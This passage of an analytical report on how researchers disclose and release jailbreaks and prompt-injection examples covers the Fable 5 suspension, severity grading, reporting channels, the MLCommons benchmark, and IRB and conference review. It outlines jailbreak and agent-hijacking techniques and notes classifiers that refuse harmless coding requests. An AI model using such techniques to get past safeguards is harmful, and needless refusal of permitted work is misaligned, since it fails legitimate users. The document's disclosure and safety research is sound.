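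Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter had given no details, and the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. No tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially stop all new releases by the leading developers.

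Anthropic then asked Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security and a designer of Microsoft's first bug bounty, to read the report. Moussouris describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked Fable 5 for a security review of open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted, and it refused. They then asked it to repair the code, which it did, and through several manual steps they turned its output into scripts that test the repairs. Fortune (2026) reported that the technique consisted of three ordinary words.

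Moussouris considers this normal defensive work and sees no way to stop it without making the model worse at repairing software. Attackers could still use foreign and open-weight models that the order did not cover. Techzine reported that more than a hundred security experts asked the government to withdraw the order. However, Moussouris appears to have been the only outside expert who had read the report, so the others were relying on descriptions of it. Moussouris told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying for the assessment (quoted in Willison, 2026).

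Anthropic's own tests supported much of the criticism. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. But Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The jailbreak had therefore given its users almost nothing they could not get elsewhere.

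Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The repair took 18 days. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and passes them to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic announced the blocking rate but no figure for these extra false refusals. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained that the model was too restrictive at its first release. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that defenders do routine coding all day, and that most of them will never qualify for Mythos 5.

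The fix in this case came encouragingly fast, but it had drawbacks that a software patch usually avoids. A patch usually removes a flaw and leaves the program's functions intact. This fix removed some useful behaviour along with the jailbreak, and did little to stop attackers who could switch to another model. The timing is also hard to repeat. Descriptions of the technique became public in mid-June, when no customer could use Fable 5, so attackers could not try it on that model. Benchmark authors cannot expect a developer to switch off its product until a fix is ready.

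### Grading a jailbreak's severity

Neither Anthropic nor the government had an agreed scale for judging whether the finding was minor. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has since drafted one for cyberattacks. It scores a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets level 0 without further scoring.

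This scheme scores how easily an attacker can obtain a technique. A technique that is already public gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. Publishing a prompt in a benchmark can therefore raise its severity, unless the prompt adds nothing to what attackers already have. Evaluators may also raise the severity level when nobody can fix the weakness soon.

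Anthropic uses the software flaw Log4Shell to show how the baseline changes over time. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021 would have scored high if no other tool could find it then. Today every security scanner detects the flaw, so the same output would score 0. An author could use these questions to sort benchmark items before release, but the draft covers only cyberattacks, and developers would do the official scoring.

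### How a finding reaches the developer

Coordinated disclosure works only if developers accept reports, and many don't accept them for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave surveyed reporting channels in August 2026 and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept a severity grade based on criteria they can't see.

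These agreements suit benchmark authors poorly. OpenAI's agreement covers every prompt, answer and finding, and Anthropic's bars participants from disclosing even repaired jailbreaks without the company's consent, so an author who submitted test items could lose the right to publish them. Benchmarks also usually test several companies' models. If one jailbreak works on all of them, the agreements leave it unclear whether a researcher who reports it to one company may warn anyone else.

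Anthropic opened a less restrictive channel after the Fable 5 order. Anyone may report a cyber jailbreak for that model without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after settling the timing with Anthropic. The channel pays nothing and doesn't cover other kinds of harm.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google says this is because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies on reporting tools inside its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools. One is a thumbs-down button with a few labels, which sends no acknowledgement. Another is a legal form with no promise of action. Neither has a place to explain how a jailbreak works.

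Google's reasoning is stronger than its tools. If a weakness is built into a model, one more example may not help, and a company that blocks prompts one by one may never finish. But the rapid-response results suggest that a few examples can block a whole class of jailbreaks for a time, and the company can at least learn from a report which class to look at.

SpaceXAI directs such reports to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies stay silent partly because they fear lawsuits, since a written record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence. They have a stake in this, because Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, but it is easy to confirm that the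 channels are missing.

One proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports year-round from people it had vetted, grade them by a public standard, and warn every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. After an embargo long enough for a fix, it would help the finder publish and pay them a bounty. It would also publish how long each fix took, which is *t* in the exposure model. Outsiders currently can't check a developer's figure for *t*.

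In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and three other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. The tool depends on developers choosing to respond. Evidence from software gives some reason for hope, since Arora and colleagues found that vendors responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had handled. They suggest that CERT/CC's analysis and contacts with vendors may explain this, though CERT/CC may also receive the flaws that vendors would have taken most seriously anyway.

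### Two opposite rules for open-weight models

Nobody can patch downloaded copies of an open-weight model, and authors can draw opposite conclusions from this. One rule is to publish attacks on open-weight models and withhold those that work on live commercial services, because only the services have customers whom a reader could attack immediately. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* withholds prompts that readers could reuse on such services. The opposite rule is to withhold attacks on open-weight models, because a company can block a published prompt on its service within days, while a downloaded copy stays vulnerable as long as somebody runs it.

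When nobody can fix the weakness, the exposure model gives 50,000 attacks with publication and 2,000 without, but this result depends on publication raising the attack rate 25 times. For a jailbreak, publication may hardly raise the rate, since attackers can use copies of models with the safeguards removed. A weakness that gives attackers no new options causes no extra harm, even if it is never fixed.

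The people who run a model can't easily protect themselves from prompt injection. Suppose a small travel agency uses an open-weight model to read hotels' web pages, and a benchmark publishes an altered image that makes this model forward customers' bookings to a stranger. Attackers can't remove the safeguards from the agency's copy, so the image gives them a capability they didn't have. The agency may never hear about the benchmark. There is a strong argument for withholding the working image in this case, especially if it still works when moved elsewhere on the page.

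The other rule also assumes that open-weight models are not commercial services, but many are. DeepSeek, for example, offers V4-Pro both as a download and as an online service, so an author who finds a jailbreak for it has a developer to notify and a reason to wait for an answer.

For prompt injections, an author can also warn the people who make agent software. They can't change the model, but they can limit what it can do, as the browser policies in *ceLLMate* do. An agency that installs such limits is safer even though its copy of the model is still as easy to fool.

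## Open, redacted, gated, delayed and withheld release

An author who has warned the developers, or has decided that there is nobody to warn, still has to choose what goes online, when, and for whom. There are five basic ways to release an adversarial example:

1. Open release: anyone can download the exact example.
2. Redacted release: the author publishes the example without its payload or some other part.
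3. Gated release: the full example goes only to people who accept terms of use or pass some check.
4. Delayed release: the author holds the example back for a set time, usually so that developers can fix the weakness.
5. Withheld release: the example stays private indefinitely, and readers get results or a description.

A single paper may use more than one.

### Publishing everything

JailbreakBench is a public test of jailbreaks and defences that dates from 2024. According to Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, its developers require people who submit attacks to release them openly. Anyone can then run the same prompts on later models to see whether the results have changed.

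Sometimes a paper can't make its argument without reproducing an adversarial example. *Blind Compliance* (2026) compares a public jailbreak with coercive control, the pattern by which an abuser dominates another person. The researchers decided that their argument required reproducing the jailbreak, and that this would do little harm because such texts already circulate freely among jailbreakers.

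*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) publishes 77 short attacks for testing the defences of AI applications. All come from public sources, and they target four imitation applications that the researchers built, so an attacker would have to adapt them before they worked on a real one. The researchers withheld the software that runs the tests. They concede that a sophisticated attacker might gain slightly from the release, which seems about right, since someone able to adapt these attacks could probably have written them.

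### Removing the dangerous part

Redaction protects people only if the author removes what an attacker would use. Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, describe a jailbreak that got GPT-5.4 to comply in 24% of attempts on a set of harmful requests, all of which it refused when asked directly. They gave OpenAI the full prompts and results before publishing. In the paper, they blanked out the harmful content of the sample prompts and cut the model's answers short, offering the full answers on request for legitimate research. But they left the structure of the prompt visible, arguing that hiding the method would bring "limited security benefit" because anyone who can write a prompt can carry out the attack.

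Readers can reuse the prompt's structure, though, and supply the harmful content themselves. An attack that is easy to carry out may also be hard to discover. In the researchers' tests, different versions of the prompt had success rates from 0% to 100%, and readers learn which version worked. The advance warning to OpenAI is therefore the stronger part of the researchers' case, although they mention no fix in their ethics statement.

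In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) had one model attack three commercial models over 15 conversations, four of which ended in a jailbreak. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the exact prompts because precise wording could help attackers, and did not notify any developer because the general approach was already in the literature.

It is hard to hold both positions. If the wording is useful enough to hide, a developer could use it to train a filter, as Peng and colleagues did with one example of each kind of jailbreak. There is also less reason to hide it if the approach is too familiar to report. Owiredu-Ashley also lists the attacking model among the releases. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on more than 10,000 adversarial examples. An attacker who can't get the four successful prompts could have the model that wrote them, if they could afford to run it. The experiment used four high-end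 data-centre chips.

### Who opens the gate

The lightest form of gated release asks users only to promise responsible use. *Just Do It!?* (2025) introduces BLIND-ACT, 90 desktop tasks that test whether agents pursue unsafe, contradictory or impossible goals. The researchers planned to release all the tasks with a content warning and a responsible-use agreement, and describe no check on who accepts it. That is probably enough for this material. For example, a criminal would learn little from the task that asks for a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a 54-gigabyte disk.

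*A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) restricts access to part of its PAST2HARM collection, which contains 100 harmful requests, versions reworded to get past the safeguards of image generators, and the resulting pictures. All the prompts are public, but most of the pictures are reserved for "vetted safety researchers" who sign a data use agreement.

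The pictures include Holocaust denial and explicit sexual images, so there are good reasons not to post them, but they are also the evidence that the attack worked. The attack itself consists of the prompts, and prompts made for one image generator succeeded on another more than half the time. Mukhopadhyay had notified OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Stability AI, but had no confirmation of a fix.

Mukhopadhyay doesn't say who does the vetting or what a researcher must show. Owiredu-Ashley offers summaries of two withheld attack goals to "verified" safety researchers, also without giving criteria. In practice, the author alone decides who gets access, and may well treat an unknown student differently from a government laboratory.

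No figures seem to exist on how often jailbreak researchers grant requests for access to their data. The nearest evidence comes from medical research, where Mirko Gabelica and colleagues reported in 2022 that they had requested the data behind 1,792 papers whose authors had said they were willing to share it, and received it for about 7%. Jailbreak researchers may be more helpful, since they receive fewer requests and know that others in the field are watching, but a promise of access on request is weak evidence that anybody can get access.

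Restrictions on access can also fail to keep people out. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) describes two collections of face photographs. In MegaFace, 69% of the images had licences that forbade commercial use, but citations show that companies obtained the collection anyway. The creators of MS-Celeb-1M took it down, but people kept downloading it from a file-sharing site.

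The risk of a leak grows with the number of people given access. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 10 people and about 87% with 200 (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). A gated release that admits everyone with a good reason will therefore probably leak eventually, but the delay may still be worthwhile if developers use it to fix the weakness.

### Waiting ninety days

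*Voluntary Servitude* (2026), a study of how attackers can use safety warnings to control AI agents, combines redacted, delayed and gated release. The researchers notified the provider of every model they tested, the makers of four browser agents and two companies that make attack detectors. Each notice included a defence and started a ninety-day embargo, which the researchers extend if a fix is under way. The paper describes the attacks in general terms and gives one example of each family. After the embargo, the complete set will go to people who request it through a single e-mail address and accept research-use terms.

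The extension is sensible because it gives more time to companies that are working on a fix and prevents anyone from blocking publication by staying silent. Publishing the defence immediately also helps people whose vendor does nothing, since they can add the instruction to their own agents.

An embargo is less reliable when an attack works on many companies' products. If five companies have the weakness and each independently has an 80% chance of fixing it within ninety days, the chance that all five will be ready is only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The researchers' decision to keep a gate in place after the embargo is therefore a useful precaution, although this gate has the same weaknesses as any other.

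### Publishing the defence and keeping the attack

*FORGE* (2026) describes how an attacker can plant documents that distort the reports of deep research agents, which search the web at length before writing. The researchers publish their scoring method, evaluation code, overall results and a defence that reminds the agent of the user's original question whenever it plans its next step. They withhold the optimised documents and the scripts that build them, and print the prompt templates only in abstract form.

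The defence cut the score for how badly planted documents distorted the reports from 38.5% to 18.3% on ten test questions. It also improved the reports. Anyone who runs such an agent can adopt the defence without seeing the attack. But another researcher who wants to confirm the 18.3%, or test the defence against an attacker who knows about it, must first rebuild the attack. The second test matters because the researchers themselves expect that an adapted attack could still get planted documents in front of the agent.

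Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, withholds all the test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It had published reports on 78 models by early December 2026. But it gives figures for individual models even on the most dangerous subjects. For example, a single attempt has a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards on chemical weapons and a 2.9% chance on biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, the chances are 5.7% and 6.2%.

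Gray Swan's stated reason for keeping its items private is to keep them out of training data, not to prevent misuse. The items are less secret than this suggests, because Gray Swan gets its attacks from public contests. In one contest, 1,179 people broke at least one model, and each of them knows what worked for them.

### The MLCommons policy

MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has published the most detailed reasoning about release. Its October 2026 jailbreak benchmark uses 264 harmful requests in 11 categories, from defamation to indiscriminate weapons. The team gave each request to eight open-weight models as written, and again after applying known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a difference of 7.57 percentage points that Maple and colleagues call the resilience gap.

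The table shows what anyone can read and what the team keeps for authorised auditors and trusted researchers.

| Material | Public | Authorised reviewers only |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Overall grade and resilience gap of each model, and averages across all models for each harm and each type of attack | Each model's results by harm and by type of attack |
| Attacks | The classification of attack types | Which attacks the team used, the finished prompts and the code |
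| Scoring | The stages, scoring rules and measured error rates | The models that act as judges, their instructions and their thresholds |
| Records | None | Prompts, answers, human labels and scores for every model |

Maple and colleagues mention only one such review so far, in which a member organisation examined how the team had implemented the attacks. They also gave developers 14 days' notice. A developer could have declined publication only if the model's licence prohibited benchmarking, and none of the eight did.

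The team treated every decision to publish as irreversible, because nobody can recall a published result. Withholding too much is easier to correct, since MLCommons can publish in the next version what it held back in this one. This is a good reason to start cautiously but a weaker reason to stay cautious, because people choosing a model this year can't use results that appear next year.

Maple and colleagues also judged each item by its worst realistic harm instead of its typical harm. For a prompt about nerve agents, they asked what the most dangerous plausible reader would do with it, even though most people who copied it would be curious or bored. For each category, they considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm could be, whether the content has any lawful use, whether attackers lack information or physical materials, and how skilled the likely attackers are.

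A worst-case test is useful when nobody can estimate the marginal misuse risk, as with jailbreaks that might help somebody plan a mass attack. Its weakness is that "realistic" is vague. A strict reading would forbid almost everything, and the policy gives no threshold for how unlikely a harm must be before the team ignores it.

The test led to different plans for the two categories that the team examined most closely. For indiscriminate weapons, Maple and colleagues expect never to publish anything more detailed than averages across all models, because the worst outcomes are catastrophic and a lack of specialised knowledge holds attackers back. Content that sexually exploits children has no lawful purpose, but the team expects to publish results for each model in a later version because child-safety experts said they would help organisations that respond to this abuse.

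For now, it does not publish individual models' results by harm category. A member organisation had suggested that such sensitive results need margins of error, and the team could not supply them. Each model faced only 24 unmodified requests per category, so a single answer changes its score in that category by more than four percentage points. Before any jailbreak, the eight models gave unsafe answers to violent crime requests 1.56% of the time on average, or 3 answers out of 192.

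The automatic judge was a bigger problem. Checked against human labels, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe answers as unsafe. These error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because the judge would then flag at least 37.9% of answers even from a perfectly safe model, and it flagged only 18.65% under attack. The answers in the check were probably harder to judge than most. The size of the error in the published results is therefore unknown, and a ranking of eight models on a single harm could easily be wrong.

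The accuracy argument for withholding these results seems stronger than the misuse argument. A list of the weakest models saves an attacker some testing, but FAR.AI's estimates suggest that this testing is often cheap. Gray Swan evidently thinks the benefits of publishing outweigh the drawbacks, since it publishes figures for individual models on chemical and biological weapons.

### What outsiders can't check

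Secrecy also hinders research. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* includes an audit of six studies of attacks on computer-use agents, covering whether the model behind each headline figure was still available and whether the exact attack text was public. By the author's count, four of the six relied on a model that has since been retired and did not release their attack text, so nobody can fully reproduce their headline figures.

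That summary is harsher than the audit's own table, which marks only two studies, WASP and RedTeamCUA, as not reproducible. The table lists three others as partly reproducible and one as reproducible using the attacker model that its researchers released. WASP's main problem is probably the retired model, because *Prismata* could still run WASP's plain attack.

Publishing the optimised text lets researchers test the same attack on newer models, though not on retired ones. The author had planned to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a direct comparison with earlier work, but Anthropic retired it before the paper was ready. Without the original text, a researcher whose imitation fails can't tell whether the model has improved or the imitation is worse than the original. The author wants future studies to release either the optimised text or the model that wrote it. The text is usually the safer choice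 because it can't produce new attacks.

In November 2025, Piercosma Bisconti and colleagues reported that language models often answer harmful requests written as poems. Their 20 hand-written poems succeeded 62% of the time on average across 25 models. They withheld the poems, printed a harmless one about baking instead, and told *Wired* that the originals were too dangerous to publish. Critics objected that outsiders could not check such a high success rate.

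The researchers also said that such poems are probably easier to write than people might think. If so, withholding the 20 poems protects very little, because headlines about the study had already revealed the technique. Withholding makes more sense if these poems were unusually effective, but then the 62% success rate is weaker evidence about poetry in general. The team also had a model turn 1,200 MLCommons test prompts into verse, and those succeeded about 43% of the time. Other researchers can at least attempt something similar. An independent laboratory could have privately rerun the test on the hand-written poems and published its own figure.

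In the MLCommons results, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave fewer unsafe answers under the benchmark's jailbreaks than to plain requests, although FAR.AI had found a few months earlier that an old public jailbreak worked on the same model every time. The two teams tested different harms and used different judges, and FAR.AI's jailbreak may not have been in the MLCommons set. Outsiders can't check whether it was, because MLCommons doesn't name its attacks.

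Readers who have only the public materials also depend on MLCommons to report its own mistakes. One attack used a small Qwen model to write its prompts. That model was also one of the eight tested, so it may have looked less robust than it is. The team noticed the overlap after running the test and disclosed it, and these readers could not have found it themselves.

Maple and colleagues left closed models out of their benchmark partly to control who keeps the prompts, since a company that hosts its own model receives every prompt a tester sends. The benchmark therefore has no results for the newest models from Anthropic or Google's Gemini.

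### Tests that wear out

Open release can make a benchmark's scores less informative even if no criminal ever reads the examples, because developers can train on the published prompts, deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain them. This is called contamination. Suppose a set of public jailbreaks succeeds 40% of the time, and a developer trains its model on them until the rate falls to 2%. If new jailbreaks of the same kinds still succeed 35% of the time, the benchmark shows an improvement of 38 percentage points when the real improvement is 5.

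Training on the prompts makes them less dangerous, at least on that developer's models, so contamination mostly harms measurement. It can also harm ordinary users. Maple and colleagues point out that a developer might teach a model to recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse even when the request inside it is harmless. This may be why three of their eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, but they could not distinguish it from other explanations, such as a model failing to understand the altered prompt.

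Publishing a benchmark's judge model and its instructions creates a similar problem, because developers can tune their own models to get high scores from that judge. MLCommons keeps its judge private for this reason.

BenchRisk, a project that rates benchmarks by how they could mislead their users, found that most public benchmarks have almost no longevity, according to Maple and colleagues. One response is to renew the test, as JBDistill does. It runs existing attack programs against a few models to build a large pool of prompts, then selects an effective subset. When that subset loses its effectiveness, the researchers can repeat the process with newer attacks. SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark, gates access to its dataset and releases it in numbered versions.

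A renewable benchmark needs a program that generates new attacks. The maintainers could keep that program private and publish each set of prompts once they stop using it, so outsiders could check past results without seeing the current test. This would suit prompts for scam letters much better than prompts for weapons, because an old weapons prompt may still work on a model that somebody downloaded years ago.

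The 264 starting requests in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark come from a public practice set of about 12,000, so developers may have trained on some of them without the jailbreaks. That would lower the rate of unsafe answers before the jailbreaks are applied and make the resilience gap look larger. Maple and colleagues plan to draw the requests for later versions from a private set.

### Choosing a release

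How much work an example saves an attacker depends largely on the type of material, and how much damage a mistake would do depends on the severity of the harm. A delay is worthwhile only if somebody can fix the weakness. If the example also works on other models, their developers need a warning too, and the embargo has to be long enough for the slowest of them. The table applies these four considerations to typical cases. Its recommendations are judgements, and unusual facts could change any of them.

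| Material | Worst realistic harm | Can anyone fix it? | Transfer to other models | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average scores across models | Slight | No fix needed | Not relevant | Open, with margins of error |
| Screenshots without planted content | Loss of privacy | No fix needed | Not relevant | Open, after removing personal details |
| Banner that steers an agent's purchases | Moderate | Partly, by developers | Fairly common | Short delay, then open |
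| Jailbreak for scam letters on a hosted chatbot | Moderate | Yes, often within weeks | Common | Delayed until every affected developer has had time, then open |
| Jailbreak for scam letters on an open-weight model that people already run without safeguards | Moderate | No | Test hosted models first | Open, if it fails on hosted models |
| Altered image that hijacks agents using a popular open-weight model | Serious | Only by limiting what the agent can do | Weak outside the model's family | Degraded copy open, original gated |
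| Record of a working break-in to a phone app | Serious | Yes, by the app's maintainers | Specific to the app | Delayed until the fix ships |
| Universal jailbreak for chemical or biological weapons | Catastrophic | Only on hosted models | Possible | Withheld, with copies for affected developers and auditors |
| Program that generates new attacks | Depends on the target | Each fix stops only some of its output | Likely, since it can aim at new models | Withheld or strictly gated, with the defence open |

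By the table's criteria, Mukhopadhyay's image prompts call for a delay. They are exact prompts, they transfer well, and the worst realistic harm is serious. OpenAI and Google can change their hosted image generators, so release should wait until both have fixed the weakness or a set embargo has expired. Mukhopadhyay released the prompts without confirmation of any fix. A delay would achieve little for the third target, Stable Diffusion XL, which is downloadable and has much weaker safeguards. But the prompts made for it also worked on the two hosted generators more than half the time, so the delay should cover them too.

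The hardest case is a prompt that gets weapons information from an open-weight model when copies of the model without safeguards are already online. The marginal-risk argument favours publishing, because the prompt adds almost nothing to what people can already get, but the severity of the harm favours withholding. Withholding is the better choice, because the estimate of the added risk could be wrong and an author can still publish later. If the estimate is right, the main loss is that other researchers can't repeat the measurement, and the author can reduce that loss by giving the prompt to an independent laboratory.

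## What institutional review examines

Authors mostly decide for themselves how to release an adversarial example, but some have the work reviewed first. The reviewers may be a university IRB, a conference's ethics reviewers, a team inside a company, or a dual-use committee like those in biology, which considers whether someone could use the research to cause harm. These groups do quite different jobs, and "our institution reviewed this" could refer to any of them.

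| Review | Who sits on it | What triggers it | What it can stop | Does it consider misuse by readers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRB at a US university | At least five people, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the university | Research on living people | The study | Usually not |
| Conference ethics review | Researchers in the field | A concern raised by an author or reviewer | A place in the conference programme | Sometimes |
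| Company review | Whomever the company chooses, sometimes including lawyers | The company's own rules | Publication by its employees | If the company wants it to |
| Dual-use committee in biology | Scientists and people who know the security rules | Work on listed germs or toxins that could have listed dangerous effects | The work, or the release of its details | Yes |

### Why an IRB rarely considers readers

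The US federal rules for institutional review boards (IRBs), known as the Common Rule, apply to research on human subjects that the government conducts, funds or regulates. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines a human subject as a living individual whom a researcher interacts with to get information, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. A chatbot is not a living individual, so a researcher who sends it jailbreak prompts normally has no human subjects, and the IRB has nothing to review.

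Some benchmarks involve people. The researchers may run a survey, or a screenshot may contain a stranger's private messages. The institutional review board can then approve the study, demand changes or forbid it. But its task is to protect the people being studied, and it approves only the conduct of the research. The rules define approval as a finding that the research "may be conducted at an institution", with no mention of publication.

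Even when boards have a study to review, 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2) also limits what they may weigh. They "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, as risks within their responsibility. The Justice Department's own version of the rules contained the same sentence in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, the government's online copy.

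A critic could object that harm from a jailbreak is not long-range, since a criminal may copy it the day after publication. The best guide to what "long-range" means is *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) by SACHRP, a committee that advises the health department. The committee recommended that boards consider some risks to people outside a study, such as the risk that a volunteer in a vaccine trial infects a family member. It also proposed a test based on how directly the harm follows from the research, not on how soon it occurs.

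The committee illustrated this with a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenage offenders. A board should consider whether the findings could stigmatise the families, because the research would cause that harm directly. The findings could also lead politicians to force such families into boot camps, but a board should ignore that risk because other people would have to make the decision. On this reasoning, misuse of a published jailbreak is outside the board's concern even if it happens the next day, since a stranger must first choose to commit a crime. The board should consider the harm if a dataset accidentally included somebody's home address, because publishing it would itself invade that person's privacy.

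The recommendation wouldn't bring most benchmarks before a board, because it concerns studies that boards already review. The limit also makes sense because critics of IRBs already complain of "mission creep", and the members have no special knowledge of how criminals use chatbots. A board may invite experts to advise it, but they can't vote.

This explains why so many papers on attacks report that they needed no IRB approval. Hu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues were probably right to answer "not applicable", since both teams tested software. But the same answer would be correct for a collection of harmless riddles and for a universal jailbreak that helps people make nerve agents, because it depends on whether the researchers studied people, not on how dangerous the prompts are.

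### The Linux patches

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether an attacker could slip security flaws into Linux by offering small repairs to its kernel, the core of the operating system. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu called such repairs "hypocrite commits" because they appear to fix a minor problem but add a bug that is hard to notice. The team sent repairs to the volunteers and employees who maintain the kernel, using Gmail accounts that hid the researchers' identities. Three contained bugs, but none of those entered the kernel.

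According to the conference that accepted the paper (IEEE S&P, 2021), four reviewers recommended acceptance, which put the paper in the top 5% of submissions. One briefly mentioned a possible ethical problem, but nobody pursued it. In November 2020, the researchers posted their abstract on Twitter, and people objected that they had experimented on the maintainers. The chairs then asked the researchers to consult their IRB, three months after the experiment.

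The board decided that the experiment was not human-subjects research and so was outside its authority. The chairs kept the paper in the programme on that basis, but the decision could not show that deceiving the maintainers was acceptable or that the experiment was safe. The chairs later said that asking the board so late was a mistake.

The argument resumed in April 2021, after an unrelated project by the same group drew attention to the paper. The whole programme committee examined the case and found that the board had received too little detail about the experiment. The committee objected to the deception, the researchers' failure to explain the study to the maintainers afterwards, and the risk of putting bugs into software that people depend on. Its members still disagreed about whether the maintainers were human subjects, but they thought the researchers could have learned as much from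 a simulated software project, with much less risk. The researchers withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on retracting it.

In a letter reproduced in Greg KH's *Re: An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the researchers also said they had not asked permission because the maintainers would then have been on the lookout for the bad patches. They promised that future work would meet the community's expectations as well as the IRB's. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) apologised for an "inappropriately designed" project.

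The experiment itself caused the harm in this case. The conference's reviewers had noted that the underlying idea was not new, and there is no sign that an attacker used the paper. The affair is therefore only indirect evidence about publication. But it is strong evidence that an IRB's answer is no better than the description it receives, and that even experienced reviewers can mistake "outside our authority" for "acceptable".

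### The Menlo Report and the rules of six conferences

The programme committee had judged the Linux study against the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. The report grew out of a dispute among network researchers around 2009 over whether they could ethically infiltrate botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. It adapts the principles of medical research ethics to computing. Under it, researchers should respect people's choices, balance probable harms against benefits, treat people fairly, and respect the law and the public interest. They should also consider people affected by a study without taking part in it, which makes the report more useful than the Common Rule for thinking about publication.

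The security field was slow to adopt the Menlo Report. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, read 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers. They found no mention of the report in the calls until 2022, ten years after its publication. Interviewees found the report hard to turn into practical decisions. Several linked the recent rules to the Linux affair, though one thought the affair had only sped up a change that was already coming.

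*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) compares the 2026 rules of six security conferences. In the table, "conditional" means that the rule applies only to some papers or that the conference encourages but does not require it.

| Conference | Separate ethics section | Weighing of harms and benefits | Steps to reduce harm | Discussion of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required | Conditional |
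| IEEE S&P | Required | Conditional | Conditional | No rule |
| IEEE EuroS&P | No rule | Required | No rule | No rule |
| ACM CCS | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| NDSS | Conditional | Required | Conditional | No rule |
| ACM AsiaCCS | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |

All six reserve the right to reject papers on ethical grounds, even AsiaCCS, which gives authors only a sentence or two of guidance. None explicitly requires every author to discuss misuse. The table may understate how often misuse comes up, though, because a general rule can cover it. NDSS, for example, tells authors to anticipate the negative consequences of both doing and publishing their research.

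Hantke and colleagues say that only USENIX Security requires ethics sections, while Happe and Cito also list IEEE S&P. The two accounts probably differ because Hantke and colleagues read calls for papers only up to 2025. The rules change often enough that authors can't safely rely on last year's.

USENIX Security's rules for 2026 come closest to a review of publication itself. Authors must consider everyone the publication might affect, now and in the future, and list the harms they could not prevent. They must also explain why they chose to do the research and, separately, why they chose to publish it. USENIX notes that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish, and warns authors against assuming that the ethical analysis of a similar earlier paper applies to theirs. Pointing out that others have already released similar prompts is therefore a poor justification by itself.

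USENIX also does not accept IRB approval as a substitute for this analysis, because IRBs are not expected to understand computer security research or its customs. ACM CCS's *Call for Papers*, which follows the USENIX guidance, calls IRB approval "neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient". It can't be necessary at an international conference because many countries have no IRBs.

### What conference reviewers can stop

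Ethics review at a conference usually begins when a paper's ordinary reviewers raise a concern. USENIX Security, IEEE S&P and NDSS have committees for this. According to committee chairs interviewed by Hantke and colleagues, one or two members read the paper, question the authors and make a recommendation, and the conference chairs decide. After the Linux affair, IEEE S&P had announced plans for a stronger committee that could itself reject papers. CCS has no central committee and leaves ethical questions to the chairs of each subject area.

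Conference reviewers know the field much better than an IRB does, and they see the paper and often the data. But a rejection only keeps the paper out of that conference. USENIX lets authors post a preprint while their submission is under review, so thousands of people could have the prompts before an ethics reviewer reads the paper. Authors could also send a rejected paper to a conference with looser rules, or leave it online.

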